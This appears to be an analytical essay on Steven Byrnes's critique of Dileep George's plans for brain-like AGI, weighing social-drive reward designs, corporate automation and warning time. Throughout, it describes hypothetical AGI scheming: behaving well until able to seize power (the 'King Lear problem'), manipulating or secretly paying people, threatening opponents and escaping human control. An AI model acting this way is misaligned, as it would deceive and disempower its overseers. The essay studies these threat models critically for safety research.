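Since U is greater than V, X must be more than 50%, however cautious the AI is. Making the AI value a guaranteed $500 more highly may deter it from rebelling, but it also makes the useless plan more attractive. The reader agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, then suggested that X would be close to 100% if people deferred to the AI. Byrnes answered that an AI with that much freedom wouldn't need to rebel, since it could leave. The example doesn't establish how likely people are to accept good advice, but it shows that caution alone won't make an AI honest.

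Fourth, George might reply that he already knows how to give an AGI good motives, as LeCun believes about his own design. Byrnes had argued at length in 2023 that LeCun's plan wouldn't work. He invites George to write down a proposal, ideally in pseudocode, so that they can discuss it. Many people would now point to LLMs, which mostly follow instructions sensibly. If you ask a coding agent to make sure that a file has no memory leaks, it will rarely delete the file's contents. Byrnes thinks LLMs behave sensibly because they imitate people, and he doesn't expect the same of an AGI that learns chiefly from reward. His answer therefore assumes that AGI won't be an LLM.

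Fifth, George might hold that nobody can build a powerful AGI without first getting its motives right, because good motives are part of intelligence. Byrnes associates this view with Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The best form of this view is that an AI with enough common sense to run a factory would also have enough to see that people don't want it to kill them. Byrnes agrees that some motives, such as curiosity, are part of intelligence, but he points out that high-functioning sociopaths can fully understand what other people want and not care. This is the best evidence in his list, and it also helps where MuZero didn't, because sociopaths have curiosity and plenty of human company, which evidently don't guarantee kindness.

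Byrnes thinks people would want to run a callous AGI because it could make money straight away, just as slave owners profited from people who loathed them and were waiting for a chance to revolt. This is his reply to the related hope that nobody would want to run one.

Sixth, the answer may become obvious once researchers know more about how AGI works. Byrnes says this idea isn't crazy on its face, but he thinks researchers already know enough about the brain to start on the problem, and that George's kind of research won't solve it. In Astera's 2026 announcement of George's appointment, McCaleb expressed a similar hope, writing that biological principles could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Sociopaths think and perceive much as other people do, so this kind of alignment would not be enough. McCaleb did list aligning current systems among the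 unsolved problems.

Finally, George might say that we can cross that bridge when we come to it. Of the seven, this is closest to what he told Faggella, and Byrnes devotes the second half of the 2024 post to it.

### What Byrnes wants done first

Byrnes asks for *differential intellectual progress*, which means learning how to make a technology safe before learning how to make it powerful. In this case, researchers would work out how to shape an AGI's motives before working out exactly how the cortex builds and uses its model of the world. Once George had solved the first problem, Byrnes would be happy for him to go back to the second. Byrnes doesn't ask him to give up on AGI, and is as unenthusiastic as George about government regulation of large training runs.

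Part of the work would be to study the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes had already complained to Richards that the neuroscientists best equipped for this study how the brain learns from its loss functions and largely ignore what those functions are. Richards had once studied the brainstem, so Byrnes encouraged him to return to it.

It is hard to see how innate drives could produce social feelings. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk magazine essay on Byrnes's work, gives the example of someone who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The bad feeling comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, but that subsystem is built by genes, which can't contain the concept of an admired scientist.

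Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains circuits he calls "Thought Assessors", which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. For example, he thinks a fixed circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects slight signs of danger, such as tickling, but no serious threat. One assessor learns to predict the laugh. It keeps connections from neurons that improve its prediction and weakens the others. As the child learns more concepts, the assessor also starts responding to jokes and awkward moments, and the fixed circuit produces a laugh without any tickling.

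By 2026 Byrnes had sketched how similar mechanisms might produce kindness. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a "Sympathy Reward", the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy, and an "Approval Reward", the pleasure of thinking that a friend feels good about you. With enemies these rewards reverse, making people spiteful and fond of picking fights, traits Byrnes would probably leave out of an AGI.

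Sympathy alone would not be safe, because an AGI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that approval would counteract this, because in people it grows into pride, respect for other people's wishes and a self-image they want to live up to. He argues that very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. But every strength in between could also fail, and he doesn't know which one would work.

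Byrnes also worries that people are good partly because somebody might catch them. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could be sure that nobody would ever find it out. *Alignment is social* (2025), a conference paper on lessons from human societies, gives this worry some support. It treats getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of any society. If societies solve that problem partly by monitoring their members, copying innate drives into a machine would copy only part of the solution. Byrnes tentatively thinks pride can survive without the threat of exposure, since people sometimes care how they would look to a cartoon character, but he says this isn't automatic.

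Byrnes's favourite plan is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would hate being confused, take pride in working things out, and tell people its conclusions even when they were unwelcome. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but his other ideas seem even worse to him. So the question about social instincts has a tentative answer, and the other two questions he put to Richards are still open.

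*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI's scruples needn't resemble a person's, as long as they lead it to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Builders would then not have to copy human sympathy. But the essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its scruples permit, and Byrnes has the same worry about his own proposal.

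The *Asterisk* essay is sympathetic to Byrnes, and its author had been arguing since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. But it describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details", and estimates that testing it would take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. The best evidence it offers is a 2023 mouse study that found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if genes specify those regions in detail and leave the cortex to learn. However, these regions also control breathing and body temperature, so the finding doesn't show that the detail has much to do with kindness.

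### Whether studying the cortex would help

Byrnes told George that research on the cortical algorithm would "basically not help" with alignment, because innate drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so studying the fine details of the cortex can't reveal which drives to give an AGI. That claim is the weakest step in his argument. A drive such as sympathy has to respond to concepts that the AGI has learned, and Byrnes's own later work shows how important that connection is.

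To give an AGI sympathy, its builders would need to find and label the parts of its world-model that represent human feelings, so that the reward function could use them. Byrnes leans towards having programmers look for these parts directly, and knowing how the learning algorithm stores concepts would surely help. His favourite plan also relies on some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts to turn a private dislike of confusion into pride in telling other people the truth. He isn't sure how this cross-talk works, and considers it a very important question. Part of the answer might well be in the cortex.

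*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further. It suggests that people get along by constantly simulating one another, and that doing what others want often feels good in itself. If so, an AI that became better at simulating people might also become better aligned. But con men are good at simulating people too, and whether pleasing others feels good may depend on the innate drives that Byrnes wants to study.

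Byrnes can fairly say that a rough picture of the cortex is enough to begin with, and that George wants much finer detail. Byrnes also doubts that being able to read an AGI's world-model would be enough to make it safe. The world-model would have millions of entries that kept changing as the AGI learned, and a company that stopped to check them might lose to one that didn't.

Byrnes could make his case with a weaker claim, that cortex research might help a good deal with alignment and still be the wrong thing to do first if it did even more to bring AGI closer. A careful group would also struggle to keep its results to itself. Byrnes notes that most people working towards brain-like AGI, including his own employer, are committed to publishing their ideas and code, and he expects others to catch up with the first success within a year or two at most.

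The harder objection to his order of work is that, in practice, researchers can't test a reward function on a brain-like AGI until somebody has built one, although they can try out reward functions on today's RL agents. George could reasonably say that this is a reason to build it gradually and fix what goes wrong.

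## 2024 to 2026: George on handling problems as they arise

George told Faggella something similar. He expected AGI to develop gradually, and thought that if it caused problems on the way, people would notice and adapt. He also wanted people to stay in charge. In the episode, which Faggella called *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, George said that "we are building this for the service of humanity". He granted that people could build AGI that made humans obsolete, but he saw no reason to.

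Byrnes and George disagree about whether handling problems as they arise will work, but Byrnes is no keener than George on regulating large training runs. In July 2026 Byrnes doubted that governments could suppress dangerous AI research at all, mainly because he expects future AIs to need much less computing power than LLMs do.

### Problems that everyone can see

Byrnes grants that George's idea isn't crazy, but he lists problems that have been obvious and severe for years but remain unsolved, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, carbon emissions, the threat of nuclear war, and cancer. He admits that he picked these examples to suit his case, and they show only that George's prediction needs an argument to support it.

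A fairer list would include the hole in the ozone layer. Scientists reported it in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut back on the chemicals that caused it. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes.

Byrnes's reasons for pessimism suggest that AGI would be harder to handle. Whoever runs a risky AGI keeps the profits if it goes well and shares the damage with everybody else if it doesn't. He compares this to laboratories that handle dangerous germs. He thinks some of these laboratories would have to spend billions of dollars a year on insurance if they had to cover the cost of a leak. Countries also cheat on agreements, as the Soviet Union did when it ratified the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued a huge weapons programme.

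Unlike the ozone hole, an AGI could also fight back. It could make threats, block communications and set its opponents against one another. It could secretly pay people, and some would take the money to feed their families, perhaps without knowing who employed them.

Byrnes argues that researchers have plenty of cancer patients to study and still can't cure the disease, so having AGIs to experiment on might not be enough to solve the problem of their motives. This partly answers the objection that nobody can test a reward function on a brain-like AGI until one exists. Testing would help, but it might take longer than people have.

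Byrnes expects George to reply that nobody needs foresight, because AGI will cause small problems before big ones. Even then, Byrnes says, people would have to treat a small problem as a sign of a larger one. They might instead fix only that problem and conclude that AGI causes only small ones. He compares this to early 2020, when COVID cases were growing exponentially and pundits mocked worries about the virus by comparing the deaths so far with deaths from flu.

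### Who will run the companies

Byrnes tests the hope that strong AI will stay a tool by asking whether AGIs, rather than people, will eventually found and run almost all companies. He doesn't know what George would say, so he considers the answers he usually hears.

Some people say the best humans will always be better than AGI at starting profitable companies. Byrnes thinks these people either don't believe in AGI or haven't thought about what it means. He argues that an AGI could gather a thousand lifetimes of experience and be as charming as anyone in history. If it needed a body, it could hire someone to walk around with a camera and an earpiece. He adds that even if Jeff Bezos never left his house again, he would still be better than almost anyone at starting a profitable company.

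Others say that humans and AGIs will be equally competent. Byrnes disagrees, but he thinks that even if they were, AGIs would take over most companies, because the supply of competent founders is limited, while an owner could run a copy of the software on every available chip and then make more chips.

A law might forbid AGIs from running companies. Byrnes thinks governments could enforce the letter of such a law but not its spirit, because a human could sign the papers while an AGI made every decision.

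Byrnes likes the idea that people would rather run their own businesses and ask an AGI for advice. He calls it a beautiful vision and wishes he believed it. But he argues that it takes only one person to wonder why they should start one great business when they could start 100,000. He imagines them founding "Everything, Inc.", where one AGI has robots building solar cells in the desert, another runs biology experiments and patents the results, and a third buys land for a gas station in Hoboken. The company spends its profits on chips for more AGIs, which found more companies, and its owner becomes the world's first trillionaire and then its first quadrillionaire.

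Byrnes thinks that calling all these AGIs tools of the people at headquarters stretches the word "tools" too far. Each AGI would have experience and expertise that its owners lacked. Working out why it had made a decision would therefore be a research project, and a company that insisted on doing so would lose to one that didn't.

The remaining answer is that companies as we know them won't exist, because AGIs will have wiped out or permanently disempowered humanity. Byrnes says this is what he really expects, but he doesn't argue for it there. When an interviewer pressed him in early 2026 for the probability of an AI catastrophe, he said 90%, with caveats about what such a number means.

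A weakness of the Everything, Inc. story, which Byrnes partly sees, is that a government may not notice a small company with a human frontman, but it will notice a quadrillionaire, who needs courts, permits and power lines. He calls the story a caricature and offers a more convincing version, in which the same thing could happen gradually as firms everywhere cut back on oversight to keep up. Governments might also tolerate this because a country that allowed it would grow enormously rich.

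But neither version shows that the AGIs would do harm. Byrnes himself says that if somebody had solved the alignment problem, the AGIs would be doing things their owners would approve of after enough thought. The company question shows that people probably couldn't rely on supervision, so a great deal would depend on the AGIs' motives. George could accept that and still call the AGIs servants of humanity.

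In July 2026 Byrnes published a revised version for a general audience. It adds a separate reply to people who say that LLMs will never run companies as well as the best humans. Byrnes agrees, and says "so much the worse for LLMs", since human brains show that something more capable is possible. He also argues that Bezos would be a much better chief executive if he had 240 hours a day, as a faster AI in effect would.

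The revision also adds the possibility of a permanent worldwide ban on AI research, imposed before an AI could be a competent chief executive. Byrnes now says outright that his own answer to the question is no, because he expects either such a ban or, much more probably, human extinction or disempowerment. He wants readers to give up the science-fiction picture in which powerful AIs exist and people remain the main characters, and is not forecasting AI chief executives.

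One reader thought Byrnes had underrated LLMs. The reader argued that managers in a large organisation have their own interests, which distort the information they pass on, and that a system of LLMs might avoid this and make better decisions than the whole hierarchy. But the reader expected a very good human chief executive with AI managers to outperform AI alone for a long time. The reader also pointed out that an AI that served people well might not need companies either, and might work as one large system with a shared memory. A future without companies therefore need not be a disaster, but Byrnes's list omits this possibility.

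Another reader objected that a machine that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. Byrnes answered that the reader was thinking of a fixed list of tasks. Nobody could have written such a list for Bezos in 1994, when the modern cloud computing business didn't exist, because his value lay in working out how to do new things. Byrnes is right about tasks, but his answer doesn't address cost. If an AGI entrepreneur costs more to run than it earns, nobody will run a million of them. His scenario needs AGI to be cheap, and its cost is one of the things he has to guess.

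### How much time there would be

George often reminded Faggella that AGI wouldn't develop infinitely fast. Byrnes compares this to saying that a supernova isn't infinitely energetic, so a flame-retardant suit should be enough to protect against one.

Byrnes's best argument is that most people ignore a new algorithm until it clearly beats the existing ones. He notes that George believed he was building the foundations of AGI, yet few neuroscientists or AI researchers followed his papers, and no politicians did. So the time available to respond starts only when a new algorithm outperforms LLMs and causes trouble that everyone can see, and it ends when the algorithm could escape human control for good. Progress in LLMs since 2024 has, if anything, strengthened this argument, because a rival now has to be much more capable to impress anyone. But far more people now watch AI closely.

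Byrnes also asks who "we" are when people say that we would stop deploying a dangerous AGI. A hobbyist could deploy one by connecting it to the internet, regardless of what the large companies had agreed. People also might not get to decide how much power an AGI has. It could set out to acquire resources for itself, as Warren Buffett did, rather than wait to be given them.

Byrnes calls another difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his realm to the daughters who flattered him. An AGI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it could win. People plotting a coup or prison break sometimes wait for a good chance instead of making weaker attempts first. The danger could therefore grow steadily without a matching rise in visible problems. Byrnes said in the same interview that he expected catastrophe or utopia to come before AI put most people out of work, so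 mass unemployment might not serve as a warning either.

This argument shows only that warnings might not come. Many coups have failed, and if many groups built many AGIs, some of the AGIs would probably misjudge their chances and get caught while they were still weak. George's position depends on people drawing the right lesson from those cases, while Byrnes's depends on the AGIs being patient or people being slow to learn.

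The numbers are much less secure than the arguments. Byrnes guesses that the period for reacting might last a couple of years, and says it could plausibly be zero. He has no measurement behind either figure. He also thinks an AGI would take months, not years, to get from random settings to the competence of an adult, because it could read, think and practise in virtual reality 10 or 100 times faster than a person. Take twenty-five years of growing up, or 300 months:

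300 ÷ 10 = 30 months

300 ÷ 100 = 3 months

At the lower speed this is two and a half years. Speed alone doesn't reduce the time to months, so he also relies on copies. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned, which he presumes would work nearly as well as ten consecutive hours of conversation.

Byrnes also guesses that the chips already in existence when someone finds the right algorithm could run tens to hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed, because he guesses that one gaming chip would be about enough to run each. He says it's hard to know with any confidence, and that the algorithm might be decades away.

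In a public exchange in March 2025, George (2025) insisted that matching hardware to an unusual algorithm was purely an engineering problem, given enough money. He joked that he would do it for $10 billion, of which $9 billion would pay for his time. If he is right, unsuitable chips wouldn't delay a promising algorithm for very long. But if brain-like AGI did need new chips, there would not already be enough suitable chips to run a hundred million copies, and people would probably notice somebody building them.

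### Checkpoints on the way to automation

In their 2023 essay, Richards and colleagues give a fuller reason to expect that people will have time to react. They argue that one species usually drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with energy, raw materials, chips and networks. They add that a superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needed people, much as people need the plants that make oxygen, and would try to preserve them.

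An AI could do without people only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and everything that connects them. The essay treats each major step in that direction as a checkpoint where people could see the danger growing and intervene. It says the steps would probably be slow, because software can copy itself almost instantly and robots can't, and that robotics is unlikely ever to keep pace with AI.

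Byrnes quotes this passage in the 2024 post and gives three replies. The first relies on his guess about existing chips, which would imply that a whole civilisation of AGIs could appear soon after the first one. This is his weakest reply, because a hundred million AGIs would still need people to keep the power on.

He then gives the example of Stalin, who would have lost a fight against all other Russians combined but ruled them by being strategic and winning allies. An AGI that needed human workers could do the same, and then spend decades, if necessary, building the robots to replace them.

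This is by far the best of the three because it accepts that AI depends on people but denies that this protects them. People depend on crops and cattle but don't let them make the decisions. An AI that depends on people has a reason not to kill everybody too early, but no reason to leave them in charge. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building things for it. They recommend training people to resist manipulation, as companies now train staff to spot phishing emails, but that seems a modest defence against an AI as skilled at manipulation as Stalin, let alone a more skilled one.

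Finally, Byrnes doubts that automation would take decades. People learn to operate a remote-controlled robot within hours, and he thinks an AGI would learn as quickly. A robot body would then replace a worker in almost any physical job and might sell for more than $100,000, so car factories around the world would switch to making robots by the tens of millions. In the July 2026 version, he adds that students have used about $30,000 of parts to build a remote-controlled robot that can make coffee and fold laundry, though it has no fingers, and that anyone can assemble a robotic hand for $1,700. He concludes that robots are limited mostly by poor software.

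Those prices suggest that robot bodies could be cheap, but a person was controlling the robot, and folding laundry is very little compared with the work of running a supply chain from mines to finished chips. GPT-6.2 Astra's partial success with a simulated humanoid gives some support to Byrnes's view that better software would make robots more useful. The checkpoints remain, but a carmaker that passes one will probably call it a productivity gain, and someone else would have to recognise it as a warning.

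### Noticing and adapting so far

LLM companies have already had to deal with one small problem. In his early 2026 interview, Byrnes said that the reward-based training they add after imitation can make a model a little ruthless, and he mentioned o3, an early OpenAI model trained this way. He thought the companies had since more or less worked out how to limit the damage. This counts in favour of George's view that problems can be handled as they arise, though Byrnes was speaking as an outsider who doesn't know the companies' methods.

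Byrnes didn't expect the remedy to keep working. He thinks it works because reward adds only a little to what the model has learned by imitation. He predicts that an AI that kept learning for years would rewrite much of its earlier knowledge, and that if it judged the changes by their results, it would grow steadily more ruthless. The remedy would then be an example of what he fears, a narrow fix for a small problem that fails on a larger one. Nobody has built an AI that would test this prediction.

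Experience with LLMs is only partly relevant, because Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to differ greatly from them. His interviewer had found coding agents so friendly and obedient that he could see why people expect AI to stay subservient. Byrnes replied that this was no evidence either way about later, more powerful AI. To be consistent, he can't treat an LLM agent's break-in as much evidence about such AI either. Experience with LLMs is more relevant to how people behave, since it shows that companies can slow down voluntarily and that bad news can take months to reach a government. But a voluntary delay means most when only a few companies can afford to build the system, and Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI might run on a gaming computer.

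### George's move to Astera

George has become no more cautious about building AGI. In late 2025 or early 2026, while his profile still named DeepMind as his employer, he advertised his blog post on the risks of *not* building it. A fair comparison should include those risks, since delaying AGI also delays whatever cures and inventions it would bring. But they are a reason against solving the problem of motives first, as Byrnes proposes, only if solving it would take a long time, which it well might.

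George has led Astera's AGI research since he moved there in February 2026. McCaleb committed more than $1 billion to the work over the coming decade and said its aim was "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". George works closely with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose team studies how the brain produces perception. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came with him from DeepMind, leads research on world-models for long-range planning. The size of this effort makes it harder to overlook than the one Byrnes described in 2024.

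Byrnes had asked George to work on motives before world-models, but the published research agenda doesn't follow that order. Astera's *Neuro-AI* gives examples of the problems the team studies, including how an agent keeps learning from experience, how it can learn world-models efficiently, and how planning arises. One example concerns how an agent works out which of its actions earned a reward when rewards are rare. None is about what the agent should find rewarding, which Byrnes has been asking people since 2022.

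Astera as an institution takes the danger seriously. Its *Neuro & AGI* warns of "a real risk that it could destroy what humans care about", and lists AI safety as one of three efforts, alongside neuroscience and AI. It also predicts that even in the most optimistic scenarios, humans as we know them will have to change to remain relevant over the next few decades. That prediction is hard to reconcile with George's hope that strong AI will remain a tool, since people don't usually have to change to stay relevant alongside their tools.

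In an earlier statement, *AGI Program*, Astera promises to keep assessing the risk of harm as its research progresses, which is George's approach applied to a single laboratory. Astera adds that some paths to AGI are probably safer than others, and that learning whether a brain-like AI is unusually safe or dangerous could guide other developers. That knowledge would be valuable, but the same research would bring the dangerous version closer, and McCaleb has committed the programme to open science.

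Astera is therefore paying for George's research and Byrnes's at the same time, although Byrnes wanted the work on motives to come first. George does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2024 post, and neither man seems to have commented on sharing an employer.
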